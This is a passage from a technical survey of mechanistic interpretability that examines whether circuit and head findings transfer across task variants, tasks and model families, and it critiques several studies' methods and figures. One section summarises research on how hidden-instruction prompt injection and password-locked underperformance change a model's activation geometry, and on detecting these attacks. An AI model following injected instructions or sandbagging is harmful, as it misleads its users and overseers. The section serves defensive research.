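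Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They created 32 variants of four tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, recalling which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. The two variants in each pair differed in one respect, such as the number of people or the order of the names. The researchers found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the model's connections, and calculated the shortfall in faithfulness:

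$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

$C_i$ is the circuit from variant $i$, and $D_j$ is the set of test prompts for variant $j$. Both circuits run on the same prompts, so a difficult variant alone does not cause a shortfall.

Some shortfall will occur by chance, so the researchers estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two bootstrap samples from the variant's 200 test prompts, measured the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on each, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. A transfer failed only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. For example, if that floor was 5.6 points and the variant's own circuit scored 0.90, a transferred circuit would pass with a score of 0.86 and fail with 0.70.

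| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. The total depends heavily on the task about boxes, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. In that task, Qwen's circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about the first object and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Transfer in only one direction often makes sense, since a circuit for a harder variant may include everything the easier one needs. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two did not work for three.

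Comparing the circuits' connections would not have predicted these results well. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for the seven that did not transfer at all.

The noise floor accounts for chance differences between test prompts, but not between the prompts used to find the circuits. Another 600 prompts from the same variant might have produced a somewhat different circuit and shortfall. Some of the 100 failed transfers may therefore be due to chance in which prompts were used to find the circuits. A tester can check this by finding a second circuit for each variant from new prompts and using its shortfall as another baseline.

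Even with a mixed dataset, an analyst who sees only high faithfulness scores could mistake two mechanisms for one. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts equally, Llama's combined circuit scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks, although the separate circuit for each task scored no more than 0.12 on the other. Most of the combined circuit's connections belonged to only one of the separate circuits.

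They propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. One version clusters prompts by which connections seem to matter for each. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, it mostly placed the two variants in different clusters. For the other pairs, the circuits found from its clusters were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Clustering can therefore suggest where the model uses different mechanisms within a task, but the analyst still has to test each circuit on prompts from the other groups.

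## Testing the finding on a different task

A language model or a shared medical image model usually does many tasks with the same weights. A tester who has found the parts that matter for one task would like to know whether they matter for another. This is easier to study than transfer between models, because a given part, such as head 14 in layer 15, is the same part whatever the prompt. The *SYNAPSE* comparison of malware and emotion data lacked this advantage because its two classifiers had separately trained weights.

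### Two tasks that share most of their heads

The best-known evidence for reuse comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a model with 384 attention heads. The first is the names task, with the sentences about Mary and John. The second, Coloured Objects, lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first to indicate that the answer should be a colour.

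The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change in one component reach only a chosen later component. By working backwards from the output, they found a similar sequence of steps in both tasks:

1. Some heads detect a repeated word, which is "John" in one task and "pencil" in the other.
2. Other heads pass this information to the end of the prompt. For names, they mark the repeated name as one to ignore. For colours, they indicate which object the question is about.
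3. A group called mover heads copies the chosen name or colour to the output.

The two circuits contained 32 different heads, 25 of which were in both. This is the 78% overlap that later papers often cite. Most of the difference was in the second step.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the heads unique to the names task could work on the colours task. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. When the researchers forced three of the "ignore this" heads, and one head that lowers the score of any word it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. With only the three "ignore this" heads changed, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. This method can't be used to repair the model, because it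 requires knowing which colours are wrong. But it is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in heads, because it shows that the heads interact in the same way on both tasks.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two circuits share some heads even if an analyst picks both at random. If circuits of $a$ and $b$ heads come from a model with $N$ heads, the expected number in common is

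$$\mathbb{E}\,|A \cap B| = \frac{ab}{N}$$

Two random circuits of 50 heads in a model with 144 heads share about 17 on average, and about 95% of such pairs share between 12 and 23. An overlap of 20 heads would therefore not be evidence of reuse. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for names and colours have 29 and 28 heads and share 25 of them, far more than the two or so expected by chance.

Random circuits are a weak comparison, however, because some heads may be useful for almost any text. Circuits for unrelated tasks are a fairer baseline. Merullo and colleagues mapped two more circuits, one for choosing a plausible end year for an event that began in a given year, such as 1732, and one for naming a country's capital. They report that 22% of the components in the years circuit and 25% of those in the capitals circuit also appeared in the colours circuit.

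Those percentages understate the overlap. At least half the components in the two extra circuits are MLPs, while the circuits for names and colours contain only attention heads because the researchers did not patch MLPs for those tasks. If we count only heads, the colours circuit contains 25 of the 29 in the names circuit, four of the nine in the years circuit and four of the seven in the capitals circuit. Names and colours still overlap the most, but the gap is smaller than the one between 78% and 22%.

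The overlap also shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. Among the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Half of the XL heads that mattered most for names played the same role on colours, but other heads mattered more there. A head can therefore keep its role on a new task without being among the most important heads for that task.

Two tasks may also share heads because their answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that some heads were reused between two tasks with yes-or-no answers, but cautions that these heads might process the answer rather than the evidence for it. The name and colour tasks have the same problem, since both end by copying a word from the prompt.

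### Silencing one task's circuit and testing the others

A stronger test is to silence the circuit for task A and measure the damage to task A, task B and several unrelated tasks. The tester then repeats this with each of the other circuits. Suppose a model extracts three kinds of information from medical notes, and silencing each circuit costs the following numbers of percentage points of accuracy:

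| Parts silenced | Loss on drug doses | Loss on diagnoses | Loss on dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-dose circuit | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Diagnosis circuit | 36 | 22 | 9 |
| Date circuit | 38 | 18 | 12 |
| Random parts | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Reading across the top row, the drug-dose circuit seems specific, because silencing it damages drug doses most. But reading down the first column, the other two circuits damage drug doses nearly as much. Extracting doses is simply a fragile task. The specificity gap avoids this mistake by comparing losses on the same task:

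$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task A from silencing task B's circuit, and $n$ is the number of tasks. For drug doses, the gap is 40 − (36 + 38)/2 = 3 points. Silencing any of the three circuits does much more damage than silencing random parts, so the model depends on them, but they are hardly specific to their tasks.

### Six tasks in five models

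Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this test on two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B, which have 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were the sentences about names, two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy school science questions and hard school science questions.

For each task, they scored a model's parts on each of 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% each time. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks and another from individual MLP neurons, using both EAP-IG and RelP to score the parts.

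They then measured consistency, necessity and the specificity gap. Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is silenced than when a random control is silenced, as a fraction of the original accuracy.

| Parts and scoring method | Median consistency | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
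|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were nearly the same from one example to the next, but silencing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as silencing the task's own. Silencing a neuron circuit did the most damage to its own task, but these circuits covered only a small share of the neurons that mattered on any one example. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for the head-and-MLP circuits, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for the neuron circuits.

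The true-or-false and names tasks were exceptions. The models answered only 57% to 88% of the true-or-false questions correctly, so some were already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. On the names task, silencing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using SAE features, suggests why. Silencing the 256 features common to most of the sentences did no harm, but silencing each sentence's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, and that the features selecting the name differ between sentences.

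SAE features otherwise behaved much like neurons in that model. Their mean specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. SAE features were somewhat more consistent than neurons, mainly because of addition.

The neuron circuits of different tasks had almost no neurons in common, apart from those for easy and hard science questions. Yet in Gemma 2 2B, silencing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the science questions by 26% to 31%. A tester therefore can't assume that disturbing one task's neurons will leave another task unaffected just because their circuits don't overlap.

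### Why circuits of large parts overlap

Li and Subramani report an average Jaccard index of 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of different tasks when the circuits consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. Even the circuits for addition and science questions overlapped considerably. They suggest that different tasks share MLP blocks because a block that computes many features will inevitably serve several tasks.

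Much of the overlap occurs because a model has few MLP blocks and EAP-IG scores them highly on every task. The chance baseline should therefore treat attention heads and MLP blocks separately. The baseline in the table does this for the addition circuit, using the average size and composition of the other five circuits.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks in the model | 208 and 26 | 672 and 28 |
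| Size of the addition circuit | 24 | 57 |
| Average size of the other circuits | 23 | 58 |
| Expected overlap, ignoring the type of part | 2 | 5 |
| Expected overlap, allowing for type | about 20 | about 20 |
| Measured overlap | 20 | 26 |

In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Any other circuit made mostly of MLP blocks must share nearly all of them with the addition circuit, so the measured overlap is about what we would expect by chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, six components remain to be explained, not 21. The same effect probably explains part of the high consistency of these circuits.

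The necessity scores are affected too. Li and Subramani say they drew each random control from outside the circuit and matched it in size and type. But the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. In such cases, they were comparing the effect of silencing MLP blocks with that of silencing mostly attention heads, which are much smaller parts of the model.

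These problems weaken the argument that tasks share a mechanism, but not the practical finding that silencing one of these circuits harms other tasks. If an intervention removes most of a model's MLP blocks, performance on almost any task will drop, and that large drop could hide the effect of a small, specific mechanism.

Li and Subramani also looked for task-specific components inside the overlapping circuits. They kept only components that appeared for every example, separated those shared by two tasks from those unique to one, and silenced each group separately. Silencing a task's unique components generally harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where silencing the unique components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

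The scoring method can change a circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. A tester comparing tasks must therefore use one method throughout, and should check whether the result holds with another.

### Features that affect one task

In an earlier experiment, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) also found specific circuits among SAE features, as reported in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They gave Gemma-1 2B short lists of examples such as "hot → cold, big → small", from which the model had to work out the task (here, giving the opposite). Other tasks included translation and naming the language a person speaks.

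For each task, they silenced the features most important to it until its faithfulness fell from 1 to 0.3, then measured the damage to every other task. Holding the damage to the target task constant is useful because silencing the same number of features might barely affect performance on one task and destroy it on another.

The damage was largely confined to the target task. The main exceptions were related tasks, such as translation between different languages, or naming a person's language and naming a place's language. Similarly, in the study's other experiments, adding a single feature's direction to the activations usually improved one task, but translation tasks shared a general feature and needed another to specify the language.

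All the prompts had the same layout, but that alone did not make the circuits overlap. However, Kharlapenko and colleagues searched only the last eight of the model's 18 layers, partly because the earlier layers mostly process individual words. They would therefore have missed any machinery in the earlier layers that all the tasks depend on. The result supports specificity among later features and agrees with Li and Subramani's result for Gemma 2 2B, for which they searched every layer.

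### When a flaw carries over

A flaw in a model trained without task labels can affect every classifier that uses its embeddings. In pathology, many classifiers share one such model. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such flaws in image models. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language. They published a journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, in 2025.

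Their medical example, which resembles the earlier X-ray study by DeGrave and colleagues, combines 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 images from a public COVID-19 collection, of which 342 were positive. They trained a classifier on embeddings of these images from PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions.

The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. It classified every test image from the National Institutes of Health correctly, but it labelled 10 of the 25 negative images from the public collection (40%) as COVID-19. With so few images, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

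To see whether PubMedCLIP contributed to the problem, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that traces the similarity of two embeddings back to pairs of regions in the images. In the two pairs of COVID-19 images they show, the similarity came from lettering that appeared on both images. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the classifier inherited a sensitivity to text from PubMedCLIP. Every positive training image came from the public collection, so a classifier built on a model without this sensitivity might also have learned to recognise the source.

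Their experiments on everyday photographs isolate the flaw better. They trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish, using embeddings from three general image models. Some garbage trucks in the data carried a text logo, so the researchers added a logo to every truck image so that classifiers couldn't use it to tell the trucks apart. For fish, they kept only photographs that contained people and rebalanced the classes.

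| Shared model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP without its main text features | 85.2% | 85.0% | not tested | not tested |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels, for comparison | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Barlow Twins lost nothing on trucks and 7.5 points on fish. Testing only on trucks would not have revealed the flaw in the embeddings that later caused errors on fish. The embeddings mostly reflected the people in the photographs rather than the fish, which causes errors only when people appear more often with some fish than with others. The photographs with people may also be harder, but the model trained with labels lost only two points on them.

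When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, nearly all of the loss on trucks disappeared. This is causal evidence that the text features were responsible. Repairing the shared model can benefit every classifier built on it, but it could also harm a task that requires reading, such as recognising road signs, so the owner would need to retest the other tasks.

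All of these image models were versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but the hospital signatures create the same risk in pathology models, most of which are transformers.

A model that looks for several diseases at once can also link its predictions for them. *RoentMod* tested such models with software that adds signs of a chosen disease to a chest X-ray. Adding one disease to a healthy image also raised the predicted probability of others. Some of these increases may be reasonable because diseases can look alike, but a radiologist can review the altered images and identify those that aren't. A hospital could run this test before using a model validated for pneumonia to detect another disease.

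### What a tester may infer about another task

How much a result on task A says about task B depends mostly on the size of the parts involved.

| Finding on task A | Reasonable expectation for task B | What to test on B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain heads and MLP blocks are essential | Many of them will matter for B too, even if the tasks are unrelated | Whether B's own circuit does more damage than circuits for other tasks |
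| Certain heads perform a recognisable step, such as copying a word | If B needs that step, heads with the same role may perform it, though perhaps not the same heads | Whether changing those heads has the predicted effect on later ones |
| Certain neurons or SAE features are essential | Mostly different ones will matter, unless B is closely related | A new ranking for B, and the damage to B from silencing A's list |
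| The shared model emphasises an irrelevant property | B is at risk if the property correlates with its labels | Accuracy on data where the property no longer predicts the label |

For a malware detector, this means an analyst who finds the MLP blocks essential for detecting ransomware has probably learned something about the whole detector but little specific to ransomware. If she finds the essential neurons, she has learned more about ransomware detection but should expect to repeat the search for spyware. Even if ransomware detection is robust, neither result would show that spyware detection is too, since a different set of parts could be fragile.

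The check takes little computing once the analyst has found the circuits. With six tasks and 200 test items for each, silencing every circuit on every task takes 7,200 runs, plus the random controls. The set of tasks should include one that has nothing in common with A except the form of its answer. If silencing A's circuit damages that task as much as it damages B, the analyst has no evidence that A and B share anything more than the form of their answers.

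## Testing the finding on other sizes and families of model

Head 14 in layer 15 is the same part of a model on every task, but in another model that head may do something else or not exist. A tester therefore has to decide what would count as the same mechanism before searching for it in a second model. The tester also needs some idea of how often mechanisms recur across models, because a full search takes a lot of computing and there may be nothing to find.

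### Weak and strong universality

Barez and colleagues distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Weak universality means that independently trained models learn the same algorithms or patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality means that their representations converge on a common form. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a version of the strong form, predicts that models become more alike as they grow and train on more data.

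Suppose two malware detectors both recognise ransomware by tracking how many files a program has renamed. If they store that number in quite different ways, only the weak form holds. The tester can then expect both detectors to depend on the number, but she has to train a separate probe for each. If the detectors also arrange programs in the same pattern in activation space, she might be able to convert a probe trained on one for use on the other by finding the rotation that aligns the two patterns.

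Barez and colleagues cite attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models as evidence for the weak form, including work on SAE features by Lan and others in 2024. Later work found that even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn largely different features, which makes the evidence from features harder to interpret. The evidence for the strong form comes mostly from measuring how similar two models' activations are, and Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found these results fragile.

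### What makes two mechanisms the same

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats a trained model as the product of its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data. A refit changes only the initial parameters, while a model from another company usually changes all three. Trott then proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

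| Kind of match | What the mechanisms share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both models have a head that copies a repeated word |
| Developmental | When they form in training | Both heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where they are, by layer number or relative depth | Both heads are halfway through their models |
| Relational | How they interact with other parts | Both heads rely on an earlier head that attends to the previous token |
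| Configurational | Their geometry | The weights of both heads occupy a similar region of weight space |

Trott considers a functional match the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the input, meet this minimum because they do the same job in models of various sizes. They also form at similar points in training, rely on a head that attends to the previous token, and tend to lie at similar relative depths.

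A functional match between two models supports the claim that they share a weakness. A positional match shortens the search because the tester can start with the layers where she found the mechanism in the first model. If the mechanisms also have the same connections, she can predict which other parts will fail when she silences one.

### A simple mechanism in 36 models

Trott tested two of these matches, timing and position, on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The models were nine refits of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each head $h$, Trott averaged the attention that each token pays to the one before it in a sentence of $n$ tokens:

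$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

If the second, third and fourth tokens of a sentence put 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of their attention on the token before, the head's score is the average, 0.8. Trott calculated this score on ten English stories at 16 points during training and followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), or less than 1% of the training. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the top scores across all sizes and refits. The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the refit, and across sizes they tended only somewhat towards the middle layers.

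In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier, and the top score rose faster and peaked higher. The higher peak may partly result from the measure, because larger models have more heads and the top score tends to rise with the number of heads compared. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and acknowledges that this does not show what they contribute to the model's predictions.

More complex circuits seem to follow a similar pattern. Trott reports that in 2024 Tigges and others traced several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models and found that they developed at fairly similar points in training across model sizes. However, all Pythia models learn from the same text, so the timing may agree less between families with different training data.

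A match in timing is of little practical use to most testers, because few developers release versions of a model from the middle of training. A match in position would be far more useful, but it is less reliable.

### Similar activations in different models

The largest recent comparison of activations across families comes from Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*. Their main analysis covers 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from eight families. The models answered 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The similarity measure is CKA, which Bali and colleagues also used to compare refits:

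$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Each row of $X$ contains one model's activations on one question, after subtracting the average over all questions, and $Y$ does the same for the other model. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For example, suppose each model has only one neuron, and its activations on three questions are −1, 0 and 1 in one model and −2, 1 and 1 in the other. The similarity is then $3^2/(2 \times 6) = 0.75$.

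Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in a question in similar ways but work out the answer differently. Findings about how models process their input should therefore carry over to other models, while findings about reasoning in the late layers probably won't.

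Their own baseline weakens the first half of that conclusion. Models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, almost the same as the 0.875 between trained models' earlier layers. The high figure may therefore come more from the transformer design than from anything the models learned. Across all layers, trained models had a similarity of 0.612, so training seems to have made them less alike.

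The low similarity for late layers (0.274) is also uncertain, because it is hard to reconcile with another chart in the paper that gives 0.917 for "deep" layers. Some divergence near the output is unsurprising, because the last layers prepare scores for each model's own vocabulary, and two models can represent the same answer with different tokens.

The models were more similar on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), although the pattern reversed for mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the input on hard questions. A head that attends equally to every token averages them, whatever it learned in training, so different models produce more similar results. A tester who finds that two models represent some inputs similarly should therefore check that both can handle those inputs before inferring a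 shared mechanism.

### How attacks change the shape of activations

A researcher can check whether the same disturbance changes the activations of two models in the same way, rather than comparing the activations directly. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, did this with six language models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They studied two attacks. In the first, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model retrieves. In the second, which they tested on only two of the models, someone fine-tunes the model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password.

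The analysis used persistent homology, which describes the shape of a cloud of points. The method connects every pair of points within a set distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. It records when separate groups join, when closed loops appear, and when the loops fill in. For example, if four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of 1, neighbouring corners connect at a distance of 1, so the four groups become one and a loop appears. The loop fills in at about 1.41, when the diagonals connect. The method uses only distances, and rotating the activation space doesn't change them, so the results are easier to compare between models than the activation values of individual neurons.

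Each point in the study is the activation at the last token of one prompt. Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of 4,096 ordinary prompts and 64 samples of 4,096 prompts with hidden instructions, and computed the shape of each sample at several layers. Under attack, the clouds generally became more spread out, with fewer loops that lasted longer:

| Model | Groups join later | Fewer loops | Loops last longer |
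|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini, 3.8B | Yes | Yes, except in layer 32 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in layer 32 |
| Phi-3 medium, 14B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | No consistent direction | Yes |

This is fairly good evidence that a finding recurs across families, but the three columns are not independent. Doubling the square's sides makes the groups join at 2 instead of 1 and the loop last for 0.83 instead of 0.41, so spreading out the points is enough to produce the first and third changes. It doesn't change the number of loops, which is the sign with no consistent direction in the largest model.

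A classifier using these measurements distinguished ordinary samples from attacked ones perfectly in every model. However, it judges thousands of prompts at once, which limits its use for detection. A simple linear classifier on single prompts already reached 99.5% or more at every reported layer of Mistral 7B. The training and test samples must also share many prompts, because the 64 samples of each kind contain 262,144 prompts in total and the dataset has only about 62,000.

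Fay and colleagues call the pattern architecture-agnostic. It did appear in Mixtral, whose MLPs differ from the others', but all six models are transformers. The attacked prompts also contain an extra task, so the change in shape may partly reflect longer or more varied text. A comparison with harmless extra instructions would help to separate the effect of the attack from that of the added text. The shape of the activations seems to depend partly on the model's response, since their local geometry differed between attacks that the model refused and those it carried out or ignored.

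### Multi-head and grouped-query attention

A model's attention design can affect what "removing a head" means. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reads them again for each new one, which takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Multi-query attention uses a single set for all the query heads.

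If a layer has $H$ query heads and $G$ key-value heads, $r = H/G$ query heads share each key-value head. Query head $i$ uses key-value head $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$, counting from zero. In an example from *Grouped Query Experts* (2026), a layer has 16 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each pair of query heads shares keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads per layer, so query heads 0 to 5 share one set of keys and values, and heads 6 to 11 share the other.

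When six query heads share the same values, as they can in grouped-query attention, a tester can silence one head's output and leave the other five working, or zero the shared values and silence all six. In multi-head attention, each query head has its own values, so either method silences only one head. According to *HydraHead* (2026), most modern large language models use grouped-query attention, whereas much of the best-known work on circuits used GPT-2 and Pythia, which use multi-head attention.

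### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that attention design affects how concentrated a circuit is more than the size of the model does. The study compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, continuing repeated sequences of random tokens (induction), and recalling facts. Venkatesh scored the heads, removed them in order of importance, and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance:

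| Model | Names | Induction | Facts known to all three models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen models needed fewer removals on every task. Venkatesh concludes that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to analyse than many researchers assume. The same result would also concern a robustness tester, since a model that relies on one head has a single point of failure.

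But one removal in Qwen probably silences six or seven query heads. Venkatesh writes that removing one key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it, and describes the intervention as zeroing values. The most important heads for recalling facts were numbers 7, 6 and 0 in the three Qwen models, and each is the first member of its group. That would happen by chance only about once in 300 times. If each removal did silence a whole group, the comparison between models of similar size looks quite different:

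| Comparison | Names | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, removals reported | 2 and 1 | 22 and 6 | 50 and 1 |
| The same, counted in query heads | 2 and 6 | 22 and up to 36 | 50 and 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, removals reported | 3 and 1 | 28 and 6 | 93 and 1 |
| The same, counted in query heads | 3 and 7 | 28 and up to 42 | 93 and 7 |

By this count, the Qwen models are clearly more concentrated only on facts, and even that depends on which facts the test uses. On the facts that Pythia-6.9B could answer, including harder ones, four removals were enough. Both ways of counting are legitimate, because a fault in the shared values would disrupt the whole group. But the results then depend partly on how a head is defined, and may be weak evidence of how the models learned to do the task.

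Another problem is that in the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so removing this head could break the model in general. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* found such breakdowns in Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same family.

As a control, Venkatesh removed randomly chosen heads from the middle layers, which did no harm. This shows that the model can work without some of its heads, but not that the first-layer head is specific to names or facts. To test that, a tester would have to remove the first-layer head and measure the model's predictions on ordinary text and on an unrelated task. Kousar and Zia's shuffled control would also help show whether the layer is sensitive to any disturbance of that size.

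General damage could also explain why the same Qwen heads mattered for both easy and hard facts. Venkatesh sees this stability as encouraging for safety monitoring, but an operator could learn little about any particular behaviour from a head that matters for nearly everything.

The two families also differ in training data, training recipe and vocabulary, as Venkatesh acknowledges. For facts, the prompts differed too, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen answering questions. The name task was also harder for some models than the paper suggests. Before any removal, Pythia-160M gave the right name a logit advantage of only 0.29, or odds of about 1.3 to 1, compared with 3.9 to 1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A removal could therefore erase Pythia-160M's advantage with a smaller effect on the logits.

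Several figures also need checking. In the results table, one removal was enough to destroy fact recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but in the text it took eight. The paper also gives the same 97.2% loss in Qwen2.5-1.5B for removing one key-value head and for removing every head in the layer.

### How the findings changed with size

Venkatesh also tested the name task on three sizes of Pythia. The most important head was in layer 8 of the 12-layer model, layer 12 of the 24-layer model and layer 16 of the 32-layer model. Venkatesh describes this as a shift to deeper layers, but relative to the model's depth, the head moved earlier, from about two thirds of the way through the smallest model to halfway through the other two. A tester moving from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B would have done well to start searching in the middle layers.

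The same approach would have failed in Qwen. The most important head for names was in the last of 24 layers in the 0.5B model, but in the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models. The most important head for facts moved from layer 4 to the first layer. Venkatesh calls the change in fact recall a phase transition, meaning a sudden reorganisation above some critical size. But one trained model at each of three sizes is too few to distinguish a threshold from ordinary variation between training runs. Either way, a circuit's location in a small model can be a poor guide to its location in a larger one from the same family.

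Work on a much larger model suggests that methods may transfer more easily than explanations. Venkatesh describes a 2023 study in which Lieberum and others applied standard circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The techniques worked, but the researchers could only partly explain what the components they found did.

### A comparison that seems to show the opposite

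Usama and Chang also silenced single heads, and their results appear to contradict Venkatesh's. They zeroed the output of each head at three depths in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Zeroing the most influential head changed 43% to 63% of the answers in the models they classified as multi-head, and 20% in those they classified as grouped-query. By this measure, multi-head models depend more on single heads than grouped-query models do.

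Most of the disagreement disappears once the models have the right labels. Venkatesh lists Qwen2.5 as a grouped-query family, and Google's report *Gemma* (2024) states that the first Gemma 2B model uses multi-query attention. Usama and Chang labelled all of these models multi-head.

| Model | Label in the study | Actual design | Most answers changed by one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multi-head | Grouped-query | 63.3% |
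| SmolLM2-1.7B | Multi-head | Multi-head | 46.7% |
| Gemma 2B (first generation) | Multi-head | Multi-query | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multi-head | Grouped-query | 43.3% |
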